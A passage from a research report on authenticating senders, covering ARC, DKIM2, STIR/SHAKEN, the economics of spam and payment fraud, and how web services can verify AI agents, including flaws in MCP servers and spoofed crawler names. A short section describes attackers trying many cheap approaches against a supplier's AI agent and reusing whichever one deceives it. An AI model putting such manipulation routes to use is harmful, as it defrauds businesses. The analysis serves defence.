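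Part of the difficulty is the amount of work. If 500 receivers each had to judge 1,000 forwarders, they would make 500,000 decisions and have to revisit them as forwarders changed. A shared rating service would need only 1,000 ratings, but somebody would have to pay for it and protect it from manipulation. According to Adams and Levine, attempts to build such a service at internet scale failed throughout the ten years, and there is no known plan for another. Attackers can also use allow lists to choose targets, since a forged message gains the most by passing through a forwarder that receivers already trust.

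Receivers also had no shared rules on practical questions, such as how many hops to accept or what to do when two forwarders' reports conflicted. The same chain could therefore get a message accepted at one mail provider and have no effect at another.

Adams and Levine summarize operators' experience but give no measurements, such as how many messages carried ARC or how many genuine ones it saved. Their account is good evidence that no general reputation system appeared, but weaker evidence of how much ARC helped its users.

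### Operators who still use ARC

Seth Blank (2026), who co-wrote the ARC specification, objected on the DMARC group's mailing list that Google and Microsoft had strongly adopted ARC and found it valuable. He pointed to their support pages, which tell senders who modify messages to add ARC signatures, and asked for usage data before the IETF abandoned a working standard. In the group's charter, however, the IETF concludes that ARC has had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact".

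These positions can be reconciled, because two companies that handle an enormous amount of mail can each benefit from a private list of trusted forwarders, while a small mail server gains nothing from ARC if nobody has it on a list. Blank's view also shifted quickly. By February 1, after hearing from two people on the mailing list and from others in private, Blank was more comfortable with retiring ARC before a successor was ready, according to *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*.

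*ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (June 2026), an article on the blog of the vendor CaptainDNS, argued that ARC was still necessary in practice for companies sending bulk mail to Apple's iCloud and for people forwarding mail to Gmail. This is the vendor's interpretation of the providers' requirements, and it doesn't show how often ARC changes what happens to a message.

The retirement has stalled. The IETF rechartered the group in April 2026 for this one task and gave it six months. A second version of the draft came out on October 21, and the IETF had set November 30 as the date for requesting approval. But on November 24, Touil (2026) reported in *IETF Puts ARC Retirement on Hold Until DKIM2 Is Finished* that the group's chair had proposed shelving the draft until the successor, DKIM2, was complete. Despite the headline, no decision had been made.

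### A two-hop message under DKIM2

DKIM2 lets the final receiver check the original message for itself instead of accepting a forwarder's report. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, who work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, describe it in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (2026). It makes two main additions to DKIM. Each signature includes the addresses used for that hop, and each forwarder that changes a message supplies instructions for undoing the change. Gondwana, an early critic of ARC, started a discussion in 2017 titled *ARC-Seal is meaningless security theatre*.

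Suppose Dana sends a 12-line message with the subject "Seat counts" to forum@trade.example. The list changes the subject to "[Trade] Seat counts", adds a two-line footer, and sends a copy to Borea. Without the hashes, timestamps and signature values, and with the encoded parts written out, the new headers would look like this:

```
Message-Instance: m=1  (hashes of Dana's original)
DKIM2-Signature:  i=1; m=1; d=acme.example;
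                  mf=<dana@acme.example>;
                  rt=<forum@trade.example>

Message-Instance: m=2  (hashes of the changed message)
  Recipe: {"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Seat counts"]}]},
           "b": [{"c": [1, 12]}]}
DKIM2-Signature:  i=2; m=2; d=trade.example; f=exploded;
                  mf=<bounce@trade.example>;
                  rt=<sales@borea.example>
```

In each signature, "d" is the domain that signs, "mf" is the envelope sender and "rt" is the recipient. A Recipe is a set of instructions for undoing changes. This one restores the old subject and keeps only lines 1 to 12 of the body, which removes the footer. The "exploded" flag indicates that the list has sent the message to more than one address.

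Borea's server can then make these checks:

1. It compares the sender and recipient addresses used for this delivery with those in the second signature. They must match exactly.
2. It confirms that trade.example, which sent the second hop, was the destination of the first.
3. It checks that each signing domain matches the envelope sender for its hop.
4. It verifies the list's signature and compares the message with the second set of hashes.
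5. It applies the Recipe and compares the result with the first set of hashes.
6. It verifies Acme's signature, using Acme's public key from the DNS.
7. It confirms that the From line, which the list left alone, matches acme.example.

It also rejects signatures that are more than 14 days old or dated more than a day in the future.

If the list had invented the message, step 6 would fail because the list doesn't have Acme's private key. So Borea can tell that Acme signed the original without trusting the list, and can see exactly which words the list added.

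Clayton and colleagues also forbid a forwarder to sign a message that already has DKIM2 headers unless the whole chain verifies or the two sides have a separate arrangement. This rule addresses a problem Shen and colleagues found, in which careless forwarders put valid signatures on forged mail. A forwarder can delete the old headers and start a new chain, but the From line must then match a domain for which it can sign, so a message that kept Dana's address there wouldn't pass.

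### What DKIM2 still leaves to the receiver

DKIM2 makes replay harder to hide. In the 2025 attack that reused Google's security alert, Google's DKIM2 signature would have included the attacker's own address as the destination. If the attacker had then sent the alert unchanged to Nick Johnson, the first check would have failed. The attacker could have added a second hop only by signing for the domain that received the alert.

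An attacker who owns that domain can do this, and the message may then pass, but the chain identifies the domain that resent it. A large mail provider can also count identical messages that came through an intermediary without an "exploded" flag. Clayton and colleagues concede that counting doesn't help a receiver that sees only one copy, as in a carefully targeted attack.

A pass also doesn't mean the changes were harmless. If the list adds a link to a phishing site and declares the addition correctly, every check succeeds. Borea still has to decide whether to trust trade.example's additions, but unlike under ARC, it no longer has to decide whether Acme sent the original.

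Some companies can't or won't supply a Recipe for the body. A security service that rewrites a customer's incoming mail, for example, may use a "null" Recipe, which marks the earlier version as impossible to reconstruct. The message then can't fully pass. Clayton and colleagues expect this only where the service has a contract with the next recipient, and warn that further forwarding may fail. This resembles ARC's allow lists, except that the gap is visible in the chain.

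A company that forwards mail for others may receive it at one domain and send it on from another, which would break the link in step 2. To preserve the link, the company can add an extra signature from the first domain that names the second as the next signer. This requires a private key for the first domain, so a stranger can't insert itself into the path.

The draft dates from November 1, 2026, and may still change. Stalwart, a maker of mail-server software, announced support for an earlier version and described its product as the first to have it. On November 26, Touil (2026) reported in *IETF to Test DKIM2 Signing on Its Own Mailing Lists* that the IETF was preparing a trial, starting with the list for discussing DKIM itself. The trial will use rewritten From addresses, so the list will be responsible for the address that readers see. In theory, DKIM2 addresses ARC's main weakness well,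 but it has no operating record comparable to ARC's ten years.

### Three levels of claim about a caller

Telephone networks had a problem much like email's, because a caller's equipment could supply any number as the caller ID. Blocking every call whose caller ID didn't match the line it came from would have stopped legitimate calls. For instance, a call center working for Acme may properly display Acme's number when calling from its own line.

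The US solution is a pair of technical frameworks known as STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company that puts a call onto the network signs a short token, and the company that delivers the call checks it. The contents look like this:

```json
{
  "attest": "A",
  "orig": { "tn": "12025550142" },
  "dest": { "tn": ["12125550187"] },
  "iat": 1796490000,
  "origid": "6b1e3f0a-52c4-4d0e-9a57-1f0c8e2b7d44"
}
```

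The token gives the calling number, the number called and the time of signing. Its last field is an identifier that helps investigators trace the call. Because the signature covers the number called, a thief can't use a copied token to call somebody else. The receiving company can also check the time of signing and refuse an old token.

The "attest" field holds one of three levels:

| Level | Does the signer know the customer? | Has the signer established the customer's right to the number? |
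|---|---|---|
| A, full | Yes | Yes |
| B, partial | Yes | No |
| C, gateway | No; the call entered the signer's network from elsewhere | No |

A phone company might use level C for a call that arrives from abroad. Investigators can still use that level to learn where the call entered the network.

The token addresses spoofed numbers, which are only one part of the problem of unwanted calls. None of the levels describes the caller's intentions, so a fraudster who rents a telephone number and calls from it can correctly receive an A. The token also doesn't contain the caller's name or business.

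### Signed calls, lost signatures and false claims

Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, required large ones to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 30, 2021. Smaller companies had more time.

Many signatures still don't reach the other end. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, publishes counts from phone companies that use its products. In its 2024 counts, roughly two in five calls still had a signature when they arrived. These companies aren't a random sample of the industry, so the figure is only a guide.

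Older equipment is an important reason that calls arrive without a signed token. The token travels in a header of the internet protocol that sets up calls, and traditional telephone circuits can't carry that header. If a call crosses one such circuit anywhere on its route, the token is lost, even if the first and last companies both have modern networks. The last company then can't distinguish a call that lost its token from one that never had one.

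The FCC at first exempted networks that couldn't carry the token, as long as their operators worked toward a solution. In April 2025, it proposed ending this exemption after a transition period. Phone companies would have to replace the old equipment or use another method, such as sending the token separately over the internet for the receiving company to collect.

A signature that arrives can still be wrong. TransNexus has found robocalls (automated calls that play a recording) signed at every level, including A. Some of those labels may be accurate because the robocaller had a right to the number, but others come from signers that didn't check.

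The best-known false claim concerned calls to New Hampshire voters on January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. The calls used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting, and displayed the number of a well-known local Democrat. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of them at level A without verifying that its customer could use the number. The FCC investigated, and in August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and follow stricter procedures for checking customers.

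That comes to about $251 for each call, far more than an ordinary phone call earns. But a penalty deters careless signing only if the signer expects to be caught, and these calls were unusually conspicuous. An unremarkable robocall is much less likely to lead to an investigation.

The FCC has also clarified who is responsible for a signature. Some phone companies had paid an outside firm to sign their calls with that firm's certificate, which hid the identity of the phone company that knew the customer. Under rules that took effect in September 2025, a phone company may still hire another firm to do the technical work, but the phone company must choose the attestation level itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate.

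Exclusion is the FCC's strongest tool. Phone companies must describe their efforts against robocalls in an FCC database, and other companies must refuse calls that come directly from a company that isn't listed. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies with deficient filings. Removal can cost a phone company more than a fine because most of its business depends on reaching other companies' customers.

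### What agent platforms can learn from both

ARC and STIR/SHAKEN differ in almost every choice that an agent platform would face:

| | ARC | STIR/SHAKEN |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Required by US law, with exceptions for older networks |
| Who can sign | Anyone with a domain | Phone companies that hold an approved certificate |
| What the signer states | What its checks found when the message arrived | How well it knows the caller, and whether the caller has a right to the number |
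| Main weakness in practice | Receivers lacked a shared way to judge signers | Signatures got lost, and some signers overstated what they knew |
| Consequence of a false statement | A receiver may stop believing the signer | Fines, loss of the certificate or exclusion from the network |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law, because telephone companies were already licensed or registered businesses with known customers, while anyone can run a mailing list. Still, unlike ARC, the telephone system gave receivers a limited set of signers and somebody with the power to remove them.

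A graded statement from the third firm would be more useful to Borea than a plain signature. At the top level, the firm would state that it had identified Acme as the customer and confirmed Dana's authority to buy for Acme. At the middle level, it would state that it had identified the customer but had not checked Dana's authority. At the lowest level, it would state only that the order came through its platform. None of the agent schemes described so far defines such levels. Amazon's shared browser signature currently supports no more than the lowest level, since it doesn't identify Amazon's customer.

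The levels would be of little use unless organizations agreed on which checks each one requires. A platform competing for customers has a reason to give them all the top level, because a lower one might get their orders refused. No regulator penalizes agent platforms for false claims in every industry, but a payment network or a large marketplace could write a penalty into its membership rules. Visa, for example, already decides which agents' keys it lists.

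The platform should also sign with a key that identifies the company that did the checking. If the AI company verified Dana and the third firm only repeated the result, the third firm's signature would make the firm's evidence look better than it was. The FCC's rule on outside signing addresses the same confusion.

DKIM2 suggests a further safeguard, which is to send the original evidence with the platform's statement. If the platform includes Acme's signed delegation, Borea can verify it and needs to trust the platform only for what it added. Nested actors in an OAuth token are closer to ARC, because Borea relies on the issuer's account of the earlier steps.

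However, this evidence reduces privacy. Each DKIM2 signature reveals an address to later recipients, and a complete delegation could reveal Acme's spending limit or its other suppliers. To keep those details private, Acme would need to issue a narrow delegation for Borea before the first agent passed anything on, because a later platform couldn't remove them without invalidating Acme's signature.

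Until common rules exist, Borea will probably start with an allow list of a few large platforms. ARC's history suggests this can work well between companies that know each other. It would also shut out the third firm, however careful, because Borea had never heard of it. Borea could avoid this by accepting orders from unknown platforms when the orders carry a delegation signed with a key it already knows to be Acme's.

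## What spoofing earns and what authentication costs

How much proof Borea should demand depends partly on what a forger could earn without it. For email, the calculation fits on one line:

profit = N × d × r × v − N × c − F

- N is the number of messages the attacker sends.
- d is the share that arrives.
- r is the share of arriving messages that lead to a payment.
- v is the amount the attacker keeps from each victim.
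- c is the cost of sending one message.
- F is the setup cost, such as registering a domain or breaking into an account.

Sender authentication mainly lowers d, and only for messages that use somebody else's domain.

### What pharmacy spam earned in 2008

Because spammers don't publish their response rates, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured some by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The researchers ran several of the machines that relayed orders to the others, and changed the links in the spam to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. For 26 days they followed advertisements for an online pharmacy, counting a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

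| Input | Measured or estimated value |
|---|---|
| N | 347.6 million messages |
| d | 23.8% accepted by the receiving mail server, though many then went to spam folders |
| r | 28 sales, or one for every 3 million accepted messages |
| v | About $98 in revenue per sale |
| c | Just under $80 per million messages, the reported market price |

The sales would have brought in $2,731.88. Hiring someone to send the messages at the market price would have cost nearly $28,000, so a spammer who did so would have lost about $25,000. Because Storm kept sending them, Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were running the campaign themselves and paid far less than the market price. The study covered only about 1.5% of the network, and the researchers estimated that the whole campaign took in roughly $7,000 a day.

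They warned strongly against applying these rates to other campaigns, and the rates varied widely within their own study. Fake electronic postcards, which tricked people into running a program, succeeded once in about 265,000 messages, compared with once in 12.4 million for the pharmacy.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. A defense can therefore be worth far more than the income it takes away from attackers.

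### What payment fraud earns

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive, employee or supplier and asks for money or information. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 such complaints and $3.05 billion in losses, an average of about $123,000. That average is 45 times what the 347.6 million pharmacy messages would have earned. For that much money, it can be worth a fraudster's time to study each victim and write every message by hand.

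The average loss overstates what a typical attempt brings in. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the APWG, an industry association that tracks phishing, includes data from the security company Fortra. Only 17% of attempts asked for a wire transfer, with an average request of $61,732, while more than half asked for gift cards. Fraudsters also don't keep everything victims send. The FBI helped freeze 58% of the money in 3,900 cases of various kinds of fraud in 2025. However, many victims never report their losses.

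### When exact-domain spoofing stops working

Suppose a fraudster sends fake invoices in Borea's name to 100 of its customers, including Acme. Each message costs $5 to prepare. The fraudster keeps $20,000 from each customer who pays, after banks freeze some of the money and accomplices take a share. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Route | Arrive | Pay, of those that arrive | Setup cost | Expected profit |
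|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borea's exact domain, without enforcement | 60% | 1% | $100 | $11,400 |
| Borea's exact domain, with enforcement | 2% | 1% | $100 | −$200 |
| A lookalike, such as borea-billing.example | 70% | 0.6% | $200 | $7,700 |
| A real mailbox at Borea, after a break-in | 95% | 2% | $32,000 | $5,500 |
| An unrelated throwaway domain, with "Borea Billing" as the display name | 70% | 0.2% | $100 | $2,200 |

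The last three routes can all pass DMARC. Enforcement changes the fraudster's best choice from forging Borea's exact domain to using the lookalike domain. Expected profit falls by about a third, and expected takings fall from $12,000 to $8,400. A study that counted only successful forgeries of Borea's domain would report a drop of 97%.

Enforcement could even increase the amount stolen. If the break-in cost $28,000 instead of $32,000, its expected profit would be $9,500. The fraudster would still prefer the exact domain, but would switch to the break-in once enforcement blocked that domain, and the expected takings would rise from $12,000 to $38,000. Closing a route can therefore leave victims worse off, even though it can't benefit the fraudster, if the next-best route is expensive to set up and very convincing. This assumes that the fraudster has time for only one route, whereas a gang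 that already uses all four would just lose one of them.

Checks on the payment itself work against every route. If they halved the amount the fraudster keeps, the lookalike would earn $3,500 and the break-in would lose money. In April 2025, a fraudulent email led a city government in Oregon to wire more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The theft failed because the receiving bank, which had already frozen the account over an earlier case, questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled the money.

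Fraudsters adapt to payment checks too. *BEC Email Trends*, a review of 2025 by the security company LevelBlue, describes messages announcing new contact details for a company's finance department. If Acme saved the new number, a later call to confirm an invoice would reach the fraudster. Rao and Reiley caution that proposals to stop spam may overlook spammers' ability to adapt.

### Which routes fraudsters use

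Fortra (2026) reports how much of the business email compromise it observes each month is sent from free webmail services and how much from domains that criminals registered for the purpose. APWG (2024) gives earlier Fortra figures for the same split.

| Source | Period | Free webmail | Registered domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| APWG | Second quarter of 2024 | 72% | 28%, including hijacked accounts |
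| LevelBlue | 2025 | More than 70% | 10%, counting only newly created domains |
| Fortra | January 2026 | 73% | 27% |
| Fortra | March 2026 | 36% | 64% |
| Fortra | August 2026 | 66% | 34% |

Most of these fraudsters could put an executive's name on their own account, so they didn't need to forge a company's domain. The shares vary a lot from month to month, perhaps because a few large gangs account for much of the traffic. Fortra's total fell by 53% between February and March.

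The two categories in Fortra's 2026 figures add up to 100%, so exact-domain forgeries and hijacked accounts have no share. Both may have been rare, or Fortra may have left them out. Mail servers may also have refused the exact forgeries before Fortra could see them. The figures therefore can't show whether DMARC drove fraudsters to webmail or they preferred it anyway.

They also count messages, not money lost. A supplier's hijacked mailbox might produce few messages but very large losses. The FBI's total doesn't separate losses by route, and the share each route causes is unmeasured.

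According to Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), criminals registered at least 10% of the nearly 85 million new names under generic endings such as .com in 2025, for malicious activity of all kinds. Blocking domains one by one is unlikely to exhaust the supply of new ones.

### Why senders wait for large receivers

In another invented example, Acme would have to spend $25,000 to find and correct every service that sends mail in its name. A strict policy would probably also lose it $5,000 in business by blocking genuine messages. The policy would save Acme $10,000 by preventing fraud against its own staff, and would save its customers and suppliers $60,000. Everyone together would gain $40,000, but Acme would lose $20,000, so it does nothing.

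Early adopters benefit less from authentication. If only half of receivers act on Acme's policy, the savings fall by about half, but Acme still has to do all the preparatory work. Receivers also gain little from checking policies when few senders publish them.

A large receiver can break this deadlock. If emails to customers earn Acme $100,000 a year, a mail provider that serves 0.1% of those customers can threaten it with a loss of only $100. A provider that serves 40% of them can threaten a loss of $40,000, more than enough to change Acme's decision. The small provider would also anger its own users by refusing mail from every sender that hadn't complied. Reiley and Rao note, in the working version of their paper, that economies of scale in fighting spam helped to concentrate email among a few providers. That concentration also lets those providers set conditions for senders, although senders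 tend to do only what is required, as the many DMARC policies of "none" suggest.

Like the small provider, Borea has little leverage over the companies that operate agents. If it refused unsigned requests, it would lose orders, and a large AI company would barely notice. Pressure to sign would have to come from Cloudflare or a card network. Operators already have one reason to sign, because signing can spare their customers CAPTCHAs. They have less reason to pay for evidence that mainly protects Borea, such as proof that Dana approved the order.

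### Charging senders in computing time

Another way to reduce the attacker's profit is to raise c, the cost of each message. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to solve a small computing puzzle for every email. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer hashes the recipient's address and the time together with one trial number after another until the result begins with enough zeros. This takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with a single hash. Someone who sends a few messages would barely notice the extra computing, but it would be ruinous for someone who sends millions.

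Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They considered spammers who buy their computers and spammers who steal computing time from other people's machines:

| | Bought computers | Stolen computers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Each computer must bring in $2 a day, at 0.1 cents a message | Spammers control a million computers |
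| Goal | Make spam unprofitable | Cut spam to 1% of genuine mail |
| Daily limit per computer | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Customers whose genuine mail would exceed the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The daily limits follow from the assumptions. At 0.1 cents each, 2,000 messages bring in $2. There were about 25 billion genuine emails a day, so the 1% goal allowed 250 million spam messages, or 250 for each stolen computer.

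Both limits are well above the average computer's output of about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, but many people send mail in bursts, and some businesses send far more than average. The last row comes from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop too many legitimate senders.

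Adam Back, who invented Hashcash, objected that a scheme could require a puzzle only for a sender's first message to each recipient. In a mailing-list reply, Laurie (2004) accepted that this might change the calculation but said it would add a lot of complexity. Debin Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, later proposed giving hard puzzles to newcomers and senders of recent spam, and easy ones to senders with a good record. This answers much of the objection about legitimate senders, but the scheme then depends on a reputation system, and a criminal who hijacks a computer with a good record gets easy puzzles until somebody detects the first spam.

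Neither version would do much to prevent payment fraud. Laurie and Clayton put the cost of running a computer at no more than about $1 a day, so a 346-second puzzle costs about 0.4 cents. Storm's pharmacy campaign would have needed $1.4 million worth of computing, but the fraudster with 100 fake invoices would pay 40 cents. Borea could reasonably use puzzles to slow down programs that copy its whole price list, but not to protect an order for $4,800.

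### What a false agent could gain

The same formula applies to agents if N counts requests instead of emails. The possible gains depend on whom the attacker imitates.

By passing as a well-known agent, such as ChatGPT's, an attacker could:

- get past filters that block unknown bots
- copy prices or articles in bulk
- test stolen passwords and card numbers with less risk of a block
- leave the agent's operator to take the blame

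By passing as the agent of a trusted customer, such as Acme, an attacker could:

- obtain goods or license keys on Acme's credit
- see Acme's negotiated prices and past orders
- change a delivery address or contact number before a larger fraud

The first disguise resembles spam, because each request earns the attacker little, so they need to send many. The second resembles business email compromise, because one success could earn them as much as the credit limit Borea gives Acme.

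Attackers would probably change routes here too. If Borea begins to require a valid signature from ChatGPT's operator, an attacker can open an ordinary ChatGPT account and have the genuine agent make the request. An attacker who can't forge Acme's delegation can try to take over Dana's account, or register as a new customer with a properly signed agent and a company name much like Acme's. These are inferences from email, and most of the inputs that would test them are missing:

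| Input | Email | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts | Security companies count what they observe | Partial counts of requests under false names |
| d, share that gets through | Delivery tests with chosen messages | Unmeasured for orders |
| r, success rate | Measured for a few spam campaigns in 2008, unmeasured for most payment fraud | Unmeasured |
| v, value of a success | Reported losses and requested amounts | Unmeasured |
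| c, cost of an attempt | Market prices for bulk spam in 2008 | Unmeasured for a complete fraud |
| F, setup cost | Known for domains, variable for break-ins | Unmeasured |
| Share of losses by route | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

### Cheaper conversations

Many frauds require a conversation with the victim. The simple formula leaves out the cost of that conversation, which language models may already have changed. In 43% of the business email compromise that LevelBlue examined in 2025, the first message only tried to get the victim's contact details or move the exchange to another channel. APWG reports an increase in phishing that begins with a plausible business inquiry and sends the malicious link only after the victim replies.

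Let k be the cost of a conversation with one person who replies, b the share of those people who eventually pay, and v the amount stolen from each one who does. The conversation is profitable only if v is greater than k/b. Suppose one in 50 pays. If a human fraudster's time costs $30 per conversation, each theft must bring in more than $1,500. If software can hold the conversation for 30 cents, each theft needs to bring in only more than $15, so even a $100 gift card is worth stealing. Cheaper conversations would therefore expose smaller companies and orders that fraudsters previously ignored.

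The evidence that this is happening is still thin. PPC Land reports that the FBI linked $30.3 million of business email compromise losses in 2025 to AI, about 1% of the total. The FBI counted a case only if the victim mentioned AI, and victims often can't tell, so the true share is probably higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI also warned that criminals can now run fraud on a previously impossible scale, but the FBI didn't measure how much AI lowers their costs. LevelBlue found longer and more varied messages, some apparently written by AI, but most of its examples still contained clumsy sentences.

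The FBI's complaint figures are consistent with a shift toward smaller victims. Complaints of business email compromise rose by about 16% between 2024 and 2025, while the average loss fell from roughly $129,000 to $123,000. But the average also fell the year before, when the number of complaints barely changed. The same pattern would appear if victims had become more willing to report small losses.

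If Borea uses its own agent to answer customers, the success rate may also be less steady. People differ in what deceives them, so a spammer can expect a small but fairly steady response, whereas copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. An attacker could try thousands of approaches at little cost, then repeat the one that works against every supplier using that agent until its developer fixes the fault. Nobody has measured how often this happens with orders. Borea can limit its losses by having ordinary code, outside the agent, enforce the credit limit and hold any order to a new address.

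## Measurements of agent traffic and agent-facing servers

Nobody has yet measured a complete fraud by a false agent, but there are measurements of some parts. Researchers have scanned the servers that agents connect to and tested whether a website can recognize an agent by its behavior. Security companies have counted requests made under a false agent name.

### Servers that offer tools to agents

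Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that gives each agent a list of "tools" with descriptions. If Borea ran one, its tools might include "look up license" and "renew license". The language model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as the number of seats. The agent's software sends this request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. Every server describes its tools in the same format, so developers don't have to write new code for each service.

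An MCP server can run on the user's computer or remotely over the internet. A remote server needs a way to control who uses its tools, but the first version of the protocol didn't require one. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the framework for remote logins, and two more revisions that year tightened the rules.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for remote servers with two search engines that index machines on the internet. They found 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 responded correctly to the protocol's opening message. These servers differed in what they required from a caller:

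| Requirement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server that requires no login can't distinguish Acme's agent from anyone else's. That is sometimes acceptable, since a public price list doesn't need a login, and most of the open servers the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

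The number of distinct services may be much lower than the total of 7,973, because the researchers counted each combination of network address and port separately. When they examined 1,118 of the servers more closely, 387 were redundant. However, the search engines can miss servers on private networks or behind firewalls. Totals from other methods vary widely. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites one study that collected 8,060 servers from six directories and another that collected 67,057 from directories and a software registry, which lists programs that people can download, whether or not anybody is running them.

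### Flaws in 119 OAuth servers

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the OAuth servers protected their logins. Before an agent can ask a user for permission, the server has to know which program is asking and where to send the user's browser afterwards. Developers can arrange this by hand, but many servers let any program register itself, a feature called dynamic client registration. The researchers tested only servers with this feature, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. Further exclusions left 119:

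| Condition | Servers remaining |
|---|---|
| Uses OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertises automatic registration | 1,118 |
| Isn't redundant | 731 |
| Really requires a login | 699 |
| Allows a test from outside | 126 |
| Completes a normal login sequence | 119 |

The largest group that the researchers couldn't test consisted of 316 servers behind strict company access controls.

The researchers logged in with their own accounts, recorded the traffic, sent altered requests and confirmed each flaw by hand. Every one of the 119 servers had at least one. The flaws fall into four categories:

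| Category | What the server does wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic registration | Lets a stranger register any return address, or accepts a program that never registered | 115 (96.6%) |
| Programs on users' own machines | Doesn't insist on a one-time secret linking the start of a login to its end, or doesn't show the user where the result will go | 102 (85.7%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Accepts an altered return address, a used login code or a login without proper protection against forged requests | 34 (28.6%) |
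| Delegated authorization | Protects its own login but not the onward login to another service, or trusts routing details that somebody could have changed | 18 (15.1%) |

The most common flaw, found at 114 servers, was accepting any return address. An attacker who persuaded Dana to approve a login at such a server could receive the resulting code and exchange it for a token. The token would be genuine and would name Dana, but Dana would have authorized the wrong program. Nine flaws from the study received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of them were of this type. The study's total is 325 flaws, although its figures for the separate types add up to 335.

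The 119 servers tested, all of which had flaws, may not be typical of OAuth servers for agents. They were 5% of those found, and all had automatic registration, the feature with the most common flaw. Servers behind company access controls, which were probably better protected, dropped out of the sample. Ordinary OAuth services also do badly on this kind of test. In OAuch, an earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite, 97 of 100 login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The difference is clearer for the one-time secret. Attempts to weaken or remove it succeeded against 68% of the MCP servers, compared with 43% of the providers that supported it in the earlier study.

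Another 2026 result is that 81 of the 119 servers logged in to a further service on the user's behalf, so they had to keep track of which permission belonged to which caller. According to Zhou and colleagues, separate research by Huang and others found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization regardless of who is calling. If Borea's server did this, Corvo's agent could renew a license using Acme's permission. This is the confused deputy problem again, and better signatures from the agents wouldn't prevent it.

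### Requests under a false agent name

DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 7.9 billion requests from AI agents at its customers' websites in January and February 2026. Impersonators most often used the name Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's crawler for collecting training data, sending 16.4 million requests under it. They sent 7.9 million as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI uses when ChatGPT fetches a page for somebody. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of the requests made in its name.

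The two rankings differ because the number of false requests depends on both the rate and the total number of requests using the agent's name. Meta-ExternalAgent accounted for nearly a quarter of the traffic from the top agents in February, the month given on DataDome's chart of false requests. If half of the 7.9 billion requests came in February, about 990 million used Meta's name, and the 16.4 million false ones would be roughly 1.7% of them. The same calculation gives about 1% for ChatGPT-User. At a rate of 2.4%, PerplexityBot would have needed about 680 million requests to match Meta's count. The rate is the better guide for a website deciding how far to trust the name a request gives.

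HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covers 16 crawlers over two weeks in July 2025:

| Name used | Genuine requests for each false one | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 5 | 16.7% |
| MistralAI-User | 37 | 2.6% |
| Perplexity-User | 88 | 1.1% |
| All 16 crawlers | 17 | 5.7% |

The overall rate mostly reflects requests that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT-User. HUMAN counted just over two million false requests a day, and about 1.99 million of them used that name.

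HUMAN calls a request spoofed if it carries a known crawler's name but doesn't come from a network source that the crawler's operator has documented. A genuine crawler would count as spoofed if it used an address that its operator hadn't published yet. HUMAN has some evidence that this doesn't explain the spoofed ChatGPT-User requests, which stayed near two million a day while the genuine ones varied between about 9 and 12 million. DataDome doesn't define spoofing, so we can't tell whether the drop for ChatGPT-User, from 16.7% to around 1%, came from a change in behavior, in method or in the websites covered.

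Both companies sell bot detection, so they benefit if the problem looks serious, and their customers may attract more abuse than other websites. Even DataDome's highest rate implies that more than 97% of the requests claiming to come from PerplexityBot were genuine.

These counts leave out agents that don't give their own names. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six used names like an ordinary Chrome browser's. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) also found that some chatbots fetch pages under generic names.

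A false name may also gain the visitor nothing. DataDome's researchers sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 popular websites, and most returned the page as usual. This doesn't show that the false names helped, because most public pages open for any visitor. In a September 2026 census of 555 sites, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) found that most home pages also opened for an agent that identified itself honestly, although three of four large merchants tested separately refused such an agent. None of these tests went as far as placing an order.

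### Recognizing agents by behavior

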